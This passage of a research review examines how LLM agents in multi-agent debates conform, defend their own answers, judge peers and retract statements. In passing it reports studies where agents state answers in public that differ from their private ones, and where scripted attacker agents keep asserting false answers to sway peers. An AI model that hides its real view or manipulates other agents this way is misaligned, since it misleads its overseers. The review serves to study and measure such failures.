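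By the same reasoning, any gap that remains without labels should be due to chance. Chance could produce large gaps here, because some of the samples seem to be small. All four of Qwen2.5-32B's rates on medicine are multiples of 1/125, which suggests 125 disagreements. With that many, the measured gap could easily be 0.15 in either direction even if the true gap were zero. Mistral-7B's results are harder to explain by chance, since it still favored its own answers by 6 to 16 points on all four sets. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

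The two prompts differ in answer order and instructions as well as labels. The standard prompt always puts the agent's own answer first and the peer's second, then asks the agent to "consider these agents' opinions", which refers only to the peer. The anonymized prompt shuffles the order, and the same phrase covers both answers. Under the standard prompt, a model that favors the answer it read last, or that takes the instruction literally, would therefore appear to defer to its peer. Shuffling the answers while keeping the labels would show how much of the coefficient comes from identity.

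Agents can also lose track of who said what when the answers are labeled. In one standard debate about tongue cancer, a Llama agent correctly chose the submental lymph nodes as the first to examine. In its next reply, it wrote "I mentioned" before a claim that its peer had made, then switched to the peer's answer. In the anonymized version of this debate, it kept its correct answer.

Choi and colleagues also varied the number of rounds and peers. The coefficient rose in the second round of debate. It fell on all four sets of questions when Qwen2.5-7B read answers from four peers instead of one, although they write in the main text that the bias can grow with more peers. The fall may occur because one label matters less among five answers.

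Anonymization could do harm if it hid which agent was an expert. To test this, the researchers gave agents roles such as doctor, mathematician and general assistant, and had them answer the medical questions. Without labels, agents followed both the doctor and the assistant a third less often (the doctor in 34.8 instead of 52.2 percent of disagreements, the assistant in 42.9 instead of 64.3 percent). But the two roles were about equally accurate, at around 80 percent, so the doctor had no greater expertise to hide. The published prompt also doesn't tell an agent which role its peer has. How much harm it would do to hide real expertise is still unknown.

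### Right answers kept and corrections lost

Anonymization cut Qwen2.5-32B's subversion rate on medical questions by 64.3 percent and its correction rate by 14.9 percent. Choi and colleagues define both rates more narrowly than the first section does. They measure subversion only in cases where the agent was right and its peer was wrong, and correction only in the reverse cases.

The relative cuts don't show the net effect, which depends on the original rates, and the text of the paper does not give those. They can be estimated from the conformity figures by assuming that exactly one of the two answers is right in every disagreement and that no agent moves to a third answer. Each agent then holds the right answer half the time, so conformity is the average of the subversion and correction rates, and the two rates add up to 160 percent with labels and 102 percent without. Combining these sums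 with the reported cuts gives subversion rates of about 68 percent with labels and 24 percent without, and correction rates of about 92 percent and 78 percent.

| Out of 100 disagreements | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers at the start | 50 | 50 |
| Right answers lost | 34 | 12 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 46 | 39 |
| Right answers at the end | 62 | 77 |

With labels, an agent that was right and one that was wrong mostly swapped answers, which leaves the number of right answers unchanged. Without labels, they chose the better of the two answers about three times in four. In this estimate, anonymization led to 7 fewer corrections but kept 22 right answers that the agents would otherwise have abandoned.

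A gain of 15 right answers per 100 disagreements would have only a small effect on overall accuracy, because the agents seldom disagreed. Five agents answered 272 questions, and 125 disagreements would be about 9 percent of those 1,360 answers. The average agent's accuracy would then rise by about 1.4 percentage points. The gain in the final vote could be smaller, because voting already corrects some individual errors. This is consistent with Choi and colleagues' finding that final accuracy was "largely unchanged" for three models on all four sets of questions.

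They also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose an agent has 6 of its 10 units of belief on the right answer. If the two answers it reads come from copies with the same beliefs, each has a 60 percent chance of being right. Reading them adds 2 units, of which 1.2 on average go to the right answer, so the expected share is (6 + 1.2)/12, which is still 60 percent. The agent's belief will change in any particular debate, but its expected value stays the same (such a process is called a martingale). Debate therefore can't raise average accuracy in this model, with or without labels.

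The proof makes the strong assumption that a statement's weight depends only on who made it, not on how good the argument is, so a sound argument influences the agent no more than a bad guess. The gains on logic puzzles in the previous section suggest that real debates can do better. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that response quality could be added to the weights.

They also looked for cases where anonymization did harm. On five science questions, a Llama agent had the right answer in the first round, kept it in the standard debate and lost it in the anonymized one. In four of these cases, it gave all the opinions equal weight and ended up with a wrong answer. In the fifth, it reasoned at length and never stated an answer. The researchers blame the model's general weaknesses. But if labels sometimes help an agent keep a right answer, we would also expect cases like the first four.

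### Recognizing one's own wording

Removing author labels may not hide authorship if an agent can recognize its own style. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models become more certain of the next token when reading their own text than when reading another model's. This held even when both models wrote as a pirate or a scientist, so the cue does not depend on the usual assistant style.

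A model can react differently to its own text without knowing that it wrote it. When asked directly, most of the models in *Know Thyself?* (2025) failed to identify their own writing, and some scored high only because they nearly always said a text was not theirs. A short review in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the earlier findings as mixed. In one study, models that recognized their own text better also preferred it more. Another found no consistent recognition, because models picked whichever text they thought was best.

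When different models debate, an agent running on GPT-OSS might favor the opinion that reads like its own, even without a label. This would hardly matter in Choi and colleagues' debates, where every agent was a copy of the same model and would find both answers equally familiar. They varied the agents' roles but not the models within a debate, so their results don't show whether it occurs when models are mixed.

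The identity bias coefficient also doesn't measure the commitment effect. It depends on the difference between $w_j$ and $w_i$, so it can be positive even when an agent gives its own answer a lot of weight. If the agent's answer adds 3 units and the peer's adds 5, the labels favor the peer, but the agent is still more likely to keep its answer than if that answer were hidden.

By contrast, the debate prompt in *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) protects the agent's own answer. It labels that answer as the agent's previous thought and tells the agent to work out the key steps again before reading its peers' answers. The agent may then consider only objections that name a specific wrong number, formula or fact. This might stop an agent from giving way to mere disagreement. But the model receives the whole prompt at once, so the peers' answers are already in its context when it begins to rework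 the steps. A program could enforce the order by sending the peers' answers in a second message.

### Removing answers that seem wrong

Anonymization leaves every wrong answer in view. Tian and colleagues remove some of them, on the theory that each wrong answer makes the next round worse. They assume that an agent with $N$ wrong answers in its context gives the right answer with probability

$$P(\text{right}) = e^{-\alpha N}$$

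where $\alpha$ is larger for agents that wrong answers mislead more easily. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the chance is 100 percent with no wrong answers in view, 74 percent with one, 55 percent with two and 41 percent with three.

The formula reflects the idea that errors mislead, but it is wrong when no wrong answers remain. If a program removed every answer, the formula would give the agent a 100% chance of success, even though the agent would have only the question, as it did at the start. The formula also leaves out how many right answers the agent can see and how hard the question is.

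Tian and colleagues conclude from it that debate can do no better than a plain vote, but they compare mathematical bounds on the two success rates, not the rates themselves. Under their formula, debate can do better or worse than a vote. If three agents are each right 60 percent of the time at first, a vote on their first answers is right 65 percent of the time. After one round of debate, the vote is right 76 percent of the time if $\alpha$ is 0.3, and 48 percent if $\alpha$ is 0.7.

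Masking happens between rounds, and Tian and colleagues tried two ways to do it. In subjective masking, the model reads each answer and labels it YES, NO or NOT SURE. The program drops the answers marked NO, and a strict version also drops those marked NOT SURE. Objective masking uses perplexity, which is low when the model found its own words probable:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log P(x_l \mid x_{<l})\right)$$

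Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $x_l$ is the token at position $l$. If the model gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. The program keeps only the answer with the lowest perplexity, so the agents see no disagreement.

### Gains and losses from masking

Three copies of one model debated for two rounds. For comparison, Tian and colleagues took a vote among six independent answers, which uses the same number of attempts but usually about half as many tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers for nine combinations of model and test. MATH is a set of competition problems. The figures are averages over five runs of 100 questions, except the 71.2 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's ordinary debate on MATH, which was calculated from the gain the paper reports.

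| Model and test | Vote of six | Debate | Subjective masking | Objective masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 39.2 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, grade school math | 83.6 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MMLU-Pro | 41.4 | 34.2 | 35.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 82.0 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, grade school math | 96.4 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.2 | 30.8 | 30.8 |
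| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH | 44.4 | 38.6 | 37.0 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, grade school math | 88.8 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 82.2 |
| QwQ-32B, grade school math | 97.4 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 96.6 |

Tian and colleagues' claim that masking beats ordinary debate in most cases is true only if one picks the better of the two masking methods each time. Subjective masking changed accuracy by between −2.8 and +0.8 points in these nine rows, and the standard deviations are mostly between 2 and 5 points. It also used at least 13 percent more tokens than ordinary debate, and in one case 66 percent more. Objective masking usually used about 30 percent fewer.

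The only large gain is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, where objective masking raised accuracy by 9 points. Without masking, debate scored well below the 77.8 percent accuracy of a single answer from this model. With masking, it scored slightly above a single answer but slightly below a plain vote. The gain may come from a shorter context rather than from removing errors. Tian and colleagues note that adding more agents made this model fail because its output grew too long, and keeping one answer instead of three shortens the context considerably. Removing two answers at random would have tested this.

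Objective masking raised the same model's score on AIME, a hard mathematics exam, by 6.6 percentage points in each of two years. Each exam has only 30 questions, so the gain was two more right answers per exam. With masking, the model scored 13.3 percent on the 2024 exam, while the vote of six scored 23.3 percent.

The strict version of subjective masking also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 71.2 to 81.4 percent on MATH and from 35.0 to 40.8 percent on MMLU-Pro, but it lowered DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 30.8 to 26.2 percent. Strict masking removes more wrong answers but also more right ones, and which effect is larger depends on the model.

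The results with six agents are hard to trust. When the number of agents doubled from three to six, the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with objective masking rose from 37.0 to 67.4 percent on MMLU-Pro but fell from 80.2 to 63.8 percent on MATH. The paper doesn't explain why the scores changed so much in opposite directions, so the figures may contain a mistake.

### When the judge shares the error

In subjective masking, a model judges answers that copies of it have just written. Suppose two of three agents make the same mistake because the model misunderstands the question. The judge shares the misunderstanding, so it will probably approve both wrong answers and may reject the right one. If it does reject the right one, masking would remove the only answer that could have corrected the others.

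A check by Tian and colleagues suggests that the judge fails mainly on difficult questions, where there are the most errors to remove. With Qwen2.5-7B, subjective masking identified all the wrong answers in 71.4 percent of cases on grade school math, but in only 39.6 percent on MATH and 6.6 percent on MMLU-Pro.

Stronger models can also be poor judges of their own work. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model checked its own solutions to 500 MATH problems. It accepted all 385 correct solutions, but also 100 of the 115 wrong ones. The 8-billion-parameter version rejected 135 of its 205 wrong solutions, but also 29 of its 295 correct ones.

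*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a judge helps by filtering answers. Its measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. The large Llama model accepted 485 solutions, of which 385 (79.4 percent) were right, compared with 77.0 percent before checking, a gain of only 2.4 points.

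Across 37 models and nine kinds of task, Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking those of a different model family. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions that they or a closely related model had written. The gains from self-checking may be small partly because newer models already check their work while solving a problem. Qwen3 models did so in 96 percent of their replies, so a second check by the same model added little. Gains were larger in mathematics and logic, where a judge can verify the steps.

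These results could arise because a judge prefers its own style or shares the misunderstanding behind the answer. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested judges that weren't told which model had written an answer. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six in a new session. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the researchers found that every model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when the answer was its own, by a factor of 2.32 to 8.53. A judge that accepts 60 percent of comparable errors from other models would therefore accept 78 to 93 percent of its own.

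Anonymity therefore did not remove the preference, and a shared misunderstanding is the more likely cause. When the models answered the same questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0 percent of the time. The images may make this problem worse than in text debates, because a model that misreads a scan is unlikely to correct the mistake by reasoning.

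Jin and colleagues got better results from a narrower check. When a model's accepted answer disagreed with its fresh attempt, the researchers reduced the disagreement to one visible detail, such as which side of the body a finding is on. A new session then examined that detail without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9 percent of the wrong answers the judge had accepted and 12.1 percent of the right ones. Debaters could likewise use their disagreements to decide what to check instead of which answer to delete.

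Using a judge from another developer is a simpler remedy, but it offers limited independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different models often make the same mistakes. The overlap is greater between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. A strong judge may therefore share errors with strong debaters even if it comes from a different developer.

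The filter in *Hear Both Sides* (2026) instead keeps answers that differ from one another. Ten agents that all repeat one argument give the next round little more information than a single agent does. Keeping a varied set preserves a lone right answer that a judge would have rejected, but it also preserves lone wrong answers, and the agents still have to work out which are right.

### Whose answers does masking remove?

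Masking applies to all the agents' answers, so even a clear gain would not show that agents had been defending their own. They could instead have been following their peers' mistakes. The two explanations are especially hard to separate in Tian and colleagues' setup. Their prompt lists the answers as potential solutions without saying which agent gave them, both in ordinary debate and with masking. The agents are copies of one model and share one judge, so they also receive the same filtered list. In the second round, nothing connects an agent to the answer it gave in the first, so the debate amounts to three new attempts at the same prompt.

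A researcher could separate the two influences by removing each agent's own wrong answer in one condition and a peer's wrong answer in another. The researcher would use known correct answers to identify the errors, so that the judge's mistakes could not affect the result. If agents recovered more often when their own answer was removed, this would be evidence of commitment, provided that the two removed answers were equally persuasive.

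## Would letting agents withdraw a statement in private help?

With masking, a judge or a formula decides which answers to remove. An agent could instead withdraw its own answer without its peers seeing the change. No published experiment seems to isolate private retraction. The closest ones hide an agent's own answer from it or compare agents' public and private answers. They suggest that secrecy can reduce herding. But an agent that answers in private has usually read the same discussion as before, and it often gives the same wrong answer.

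### What each arrangement hides

"Private" can refer to four arrangements, which leave different text in the agents' contexts.

| Arrangement | What the agent can still read | What its peers can read |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the first statement | Its reasoning, unless the program deletes it | The statement only |
| Revising a draft before sharing it | The draft and the revision | The revision only |
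| Voting secretly after open discussion | The whole discussion, including its own statements | The discussion, but not the vote |
| Deleting or replacing a statement already made | The old statement, unless the program removes it here too | Any replies that quote the old statement or build on it |

Reasoning before answering can keep an agent from stating an error, as it did when GPT-4 worked through Zhang and colleagues' questions step by step. Revising a draft in private hides the error from peers, but the agent still rereads it. Deutsch and Gerard's experiment with an erasable pad suggests that people can hold to a judgment even when only they have seen it. A secret vote hides only the agent's final answer, so its earlier statements remain visible to everyone.

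Deletion is the only one of the four that can remove an earlier statement from the context of the agent that made it, and it does so only if the program deletes every copy.

### Public statements and private answers

A secret ballot can help only if agents privately hold better answers than they state. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, measured both private and stated answers. They gave nine models a task in which each agent holds a few clues and the group must pool them to find the right answer. In every round, each agent posted a recommendation and at most one clue. Each agent also answered the same question in a separate query, after being told that nobody would see the answer.

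The researchers describe such groups with three rates. The withholding rate *c* is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway. The internalization rate *a* is how often such an agent also adopts that answer in private. The net correction rate γ is how much more often open disagreement moves agents toward the right answer than away from it. When nearly everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the small share of agents that are right by

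$$\Lambda = 1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma$$

The minority grows if Λ is above 1, which requires *c* to be below γ/(γ + *a*). With *a* = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the threshold is 55 percent. The minority then grows by 16 percent per round if agents withhold 40 percent of the time, and shrinks by 17 percent per round if they withhold 70 percent of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues also tested four models while directly controlling whether agents withheld their own answers. The gain from discussion nearly disappeared when agents always stated the majority's answer. Making them always state their own answer increased the gain only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models already gave the same answers in public as in private, so there was little hidden disagreement to reveal.

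The estimated rates are harder to interpret. An agent counts as withholding its dissent if it disagreed with the majority in the last round and now states the majority's answer, even if its private answer has also changed, for example because a new clue convinced it.

Two other experiments found a larger gap between public and private answers. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports conformity rates of 64 to 94 percent across 8 models and 100 scenarios, in groups where most agents privately disagreed with the position they supported in public. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) gave two debaters opposing roles and an off-the-record channel. Prompts that put social pressure on one debater made it agree with the other more often in public, while the other debater's public and off-the-record answers differed little. A secret ballot might reveal some of this dissent.

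*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and up to three of them were attackers that kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked each non-attacking agent for its answer in a separate call hidden from its peers. Across six models and three sets of questions, 0.6 percent of these agents ended with the false answer when there was no attacker, 44.8 percent with one attacker and 60.5 percent with three.

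With three attackers, the agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6 percent of their turns, but endorsed it in the chat in only 19.7 percent. When an agent's private answer was false, it usually ignored the claim or hedged in public. Agents didn't have to state an answer in the chat, so they could change their minds without saying so. In the experiment by Mansuri and colleagues, however, agents had to post a recommendation every round.

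A secret ballot would have exposed this shift, which could help someone monitoring the group, but most of the answers would have been wrong. The private question asked agents to draw on the discussion as well as their knowledge, so some may only have been reporting what the group had said. When the researchers asked for the agents' own view instead, the share of false answers at the end fell only from 58.8 to 53.1 percent. Removing the labels from the agents' own messages left it at 53.9 percent.

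One result might be evidence of commitment. Among agents that privately held the true answer and spoke first in a round, 27.8 percent of those that endorsed the false claim privately held it by the end of the round, compared with 1.8 percent of those that corrected it. Endorsing the claim may have made agents adopt it, or the agents that endorsed it may already have been wavering. Deleting the endorsement before asking for the private answer would help distinguish these explanations.

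### Secret ballots

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested secret voting in *Beyond the Strongest LLM*. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 proposed answers to the difficult science questions in GPQA-Diamond and then voted on them. The answer that received the first vote won 67.8 percent of the time when the agents could see earlier votes and the reasons for them, compared with 54.1 percent when they could not. Some agents cited the existing majority as a reason for their vote.

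When the agents could see which model wrote each answer, GPT-5 voted for itself more often (88.4 instead of 81.0 percent), and ties rose from 14.1 to 23.2 percent of questions. These comparisons measured how the agents voted, not whether the winning answers were right. With secret votes and anonymous answers, the group scored 87.4 percent and the best single model scored 85.9 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At least one agent had the right answer to 95.5 percent of the questions, so voting still failed to select many right answers.

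*Keep Ballots Secret* (2012) gives a mathematical reason to hide earlier votes from later voters, whether they are people or programs. In its simple model of a group choosing between two options, knowing how others have voted does not improve the group's decision. Earlier votes contain information, but the total already counts them. A later voter who follows them gives them extra influence and adds less new information.

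Suppose five voters each have independent evidence that is right 70 percent of the time. If they vote in secret, the majority is right 83.7 percent of the time. If they vote in turn, each chooses the option that looks more likely given its own evidence and the votes so far, and follows its own evidence in a tie. When the first two agree, the other three follow them regardless of their own evidence. Overall, the majority is right 81.9 percent of the time when they vote in turn.

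Secret voting can't restore independence that copies of one model lacked from the start, or that the agents lost in an open discussion.

A program can keep votes secret by not passing them on. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, also describes a method for groups that don't trust the program. Each agent first publishes a hash, a short code computed from its vote that doesn't reveal the vote. Once all the agents have done so, they disclose their votes, and anyone can check them against the codes. This prevents an agent from changing its vote after seeing the others, so it also rules out retraction during the vote.

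### Anonymous rounds on the Delphi model

The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, lets experts revise their estimates without facing one another. They answer separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's estimates and arguments, and answer again. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced the experts and the mediator with language models. They write a panelist's estimate in round *r* as

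$$\hat{q}_j^{(r)} = \mathcal{M}(Q, E, \pi_j, F^{(r-1)})$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $Q$ the question, $E$ the evidence, $\pi_j$ the panelist's assigned persona and $F^{(r-1)}$ the summary of the previous round. The panelist's own last estimate does not appear separately in the formula. A program that followed it exactly would hide each estimate from its author, except as part of the summary. When Lorenz and Fritz reproduced studies with human experts, however, they let the models keep their conversation history, as the experts had remembered their earlier answers.

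The panels predicted how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, and for the two strongest models the predictions correlated with the actual rates at 0.91 to 0.98. These tests used only one round, so they can't show whether revising helped. The reproduced studies had two rounds, but nobody knows the true values of the quantities they estimated.

Feedback brought the estimates closer together. In a study of ransomware risk, the average difference between personas on the same model fell from 2.4 to 0.5 percentage points. A measure of disagreement within the panel fell from 0.49 to 0.19 for Claude Opus 4.1 and from 0.73 to 0.55 for the human experts. Anonymity therefore did not prevent either group from converging. Lorenz and Fritz consider disagreement in the first round a better guide to uncertainty than disagreement at the end.

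### Would a model withdraw a wrong answer?

Letting agents retract a statement helps little if they rarely do so. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For example, they asked a model to name a politician born in New York City, started its reply with an answer it had given earlier, such as Hillary Clinton, and let it continue. They included a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it when asked separately, for example, where Clinton was born.

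On questions like this one, Llama-3.1-8B withdrew 25.8 percent of its wrong answers, Olmo2-7B 13.2 percent and Qwen2.5-7B 11.2 percent. On questions that named a celebrity's parent and asked for the child, the figures were 14.8, 1.5 and 2.9 percent. The answers the models withdrew were usually wrong. Nobody had asked the models to check their answers. No other agents were present, so the low rates can't be due to reluctance to back down in front of peers.

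A probe of the model's internal state predicted these retractions better than it predicted whether the answers were true. When Yang and Jia pushed that state toward "incorrect" at the end of the answer, the models retracted more than 70 percent of all answers, right and wrong. Pushing it toward "correct" almost eliminated retractions. Part of the effect came from whether the model kept writing after its answer. On the first set of questions, Llama ended its sentence or its reply right after the answer in 74 percent of cases. When the researchers added "is" to keep it going, it withdrew 57.4 percent of its wrong answers on those questions, but no more than before on the celebrity questions.

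Training can make a model retract more of its wrong answers, but it can also make it retract more of its right ones. After training on similar questions, Llama withdrew 84.5 percent of its wrong answers on the first set. About half of the test answers were right, so we can infer from the published figures that it also withdrew about 24 percent of its right answers, up from 3 percent before training. A group that lets its agents delete answers would lose these right answers too.

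The study left out models that reason at length, which often correct themselves while reasoning. They may have less need to withdraw a finished answer, and it is unclear how readily they would do so.

### Removing the answer from its author's view

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) comes closest to testing what deletion would do to an agent's next answer. An agent first completed a statement such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent completed the statement again. Ni and Zou either left the agent's first answer in view or replaced it with "(answer submitted)". In a third condition, the agent did not answer until it had heard the peers. They used only questions that the agent had answered correctly alone.

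| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Gave in, own answer hidden | Gave in, no earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

Hiding a right first answer made three of the models more likely to abandon it, and the effect on Qwen3.5-4B was very large. Llama became less likely to abandon its answer, though it received the discussion in a different format. Every first answer was right and every peer was wrong, so the experiment measures only how often models gave up right answers. Hiding a wrong answer might also help a model correct it when its peers are right.

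Qwen3.5-4B also gave in more often when a placeholder replaced its earlier answer than when the prompt had no earlier answer. The prompts differed in other ways, but a note such as "statement withdrawn" may also affect a model, so a program should not treat it as the same as a blank.

Ni and Zou then looked for signs of the original answer inside agents that had given in. They translated the models' intermediate states into words and searched for the unstated middle step (Spain, in the example). With the first answer hidden, the right middle step was among the 100 top-ranked tokens 25 to 43 percentage points more often than an unrelated one, depending on the model. The agents had therefore worked out part of the right answer again while stating the wrong one.

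However, when copies of each model debated freely, the most common stated answer after one round of discussion was right at least as often as the answer Ni and Zou read from the agents' internal states. For Qwen3.5-4B, the stated answer was right 76 percent of the time and the internal answer 71 percent.

### Transcripts that users can edit

Some chat programs already let users edit their own messages. *Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) proposes letting users rewrite the whole conversation, including the model's replies. A user who has asked about Ireland's GDP in 2021 can switch to an "Edit History" mode and write that they meant Iceland. The model then replaces the entire conversation with a version in which the user asked about Iceland from the start.

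The researchers had 17 people, mostly researchers and software developers, complete three tasks with and without this feature. Participants preferred the editable version on all five questions, including those on clarity, ease of use and whether they would rather start again. In three sample conversations, the editable version cut the average length from 581 to 238 tokens. The researchers did not test whether the later answers were more accurate. They also treated each person's three tasks as separate cases in their significance tests, which may make the results look more certain than they are.

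The user requests the retraction here, so the study doesn't show whether a model would retract a statement on its own. The rewriting can also introduce errors. The model has to supply Iceland's figures while editing, and they then appear in the history as if they were its answer to the original question. If one is wrong, the model may defend it like any other earlier answer. Some participants noticed that useful information had disappeared and asked for a way to compare versions.

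### Claims that outlive their withdrawal

Withdrawing a statement does not correct the conclusions other agents have already drawn from it. If one agent gives a wrong price and another uses it to calculate a total, the total stays wrong after the first agent deletes the price. Deleting it silently makes this worse, because the second agent is not alerted to recalculate and can no longer see where its total came from.

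By then, the claim may also have other supporters. Huang, Zou and colleagues found that in the discussions with three attackers, an agent had a 9 percent chance of adopting the false answer in a given round when none of its ordinary peers had adopted it, and a 66 percent chance when at least five had. Part of this rise would occur because some false answers are more convincing than others. But withdrawing the original claim would leave any other supporters in place.

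In the voting system of Tian, Zhang and colleagues, if an agent proposes a new answer during a vote, the program stops the vote and every agent reconsiders with the updated set of answers. A discussion program could limit the problem in a similar way, by showing each agent which of its statements used a withdrawn claim and prompting it to replace them. Peers would then know that something had changed, so the retraction would no longer be fully private.

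Deletion also makes the discussion harder to review later. If only the final answers survive, a reviewer can't tell whether five agents reached the same answer independently or one agent persuaded the other four, and can't calculate the correction or subversion rate. Barry and Hines warn that editable transcripts may be unsuitable where the law or an audit requires a permanent record.

A program can avoid this loss by keeping two versions of the discussion. The full log stores every statement with its author, the time, and any statement that later replaced it, and nobody can delete an entry. For each new request, the program uses the log to send the agents a shorter text with only the current positions. Lorenz and Fritz's system already works much like this. Analysts can read every revision and the reasons for it, while the panelists receive a summary.

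The shorter text must leave out other agents' quotations of withdrawn claims, or those claims will reappear. It also hides how often a peer has changed its mind, information that could help an agent decide whom to trust. Each agent still sees its own current answer, so the separate log preserves the history but does not by itself remove the commitment effect.

### A test that would separate the causes

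In a direct test, several agents would first answer each question alone. The program would save these answers and reuse them in four conditions, so that differences in the first answers could not affect the comparison. The agents would then answer again in each condition.

| | Answers hidden from peers | Answers visible to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden from their author | A fresh attempt | Each agent reads only its peers' answers |
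| Visible to their author | Each agent reviews its own answer alone | Ordinary debate |

The difference between the two rows measures the commitment effect, without disagreement in the left column and during debate in the right. Both comparisons are necessary because the effect in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment was much larger when an adviser contradicted Gemma than when Gemma received no advice.

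Each condition should allow the same number of attempts and the same amount of reasoning. Researchers could replace the hidden answers with neutral text of equal length, and they should try more than one replacement, given how Qwen3.5-4B responded to a placeholder. They would also have to hide any reasoning that contains the answer. The agents' real mistakes would be better than planted ones, because scripted peers who are always wrong can't produce corrections.

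The researchers would then report the correction and subversion rates for each condition. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a rise in the correction rate from about 30 to 35 percent requires about 1,300 initially wrong answers per condition. If 70 percent of first answers are right, each condition needs about 4,500 first answers to include that many wrong ones, though reusing the same answers in every condition should reduce the number.

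Testing retraction itself would require another round, in which each agent could replace its first answer after reading the others'. The program would then either remove the old answer or show it with a correction, and this could be set separately for the agent that wrote it and for its peers. To test whether an audience affects how readily agents change their answers, the experiment could tell some agents that their peers will see the change and tell others that their peers will not.
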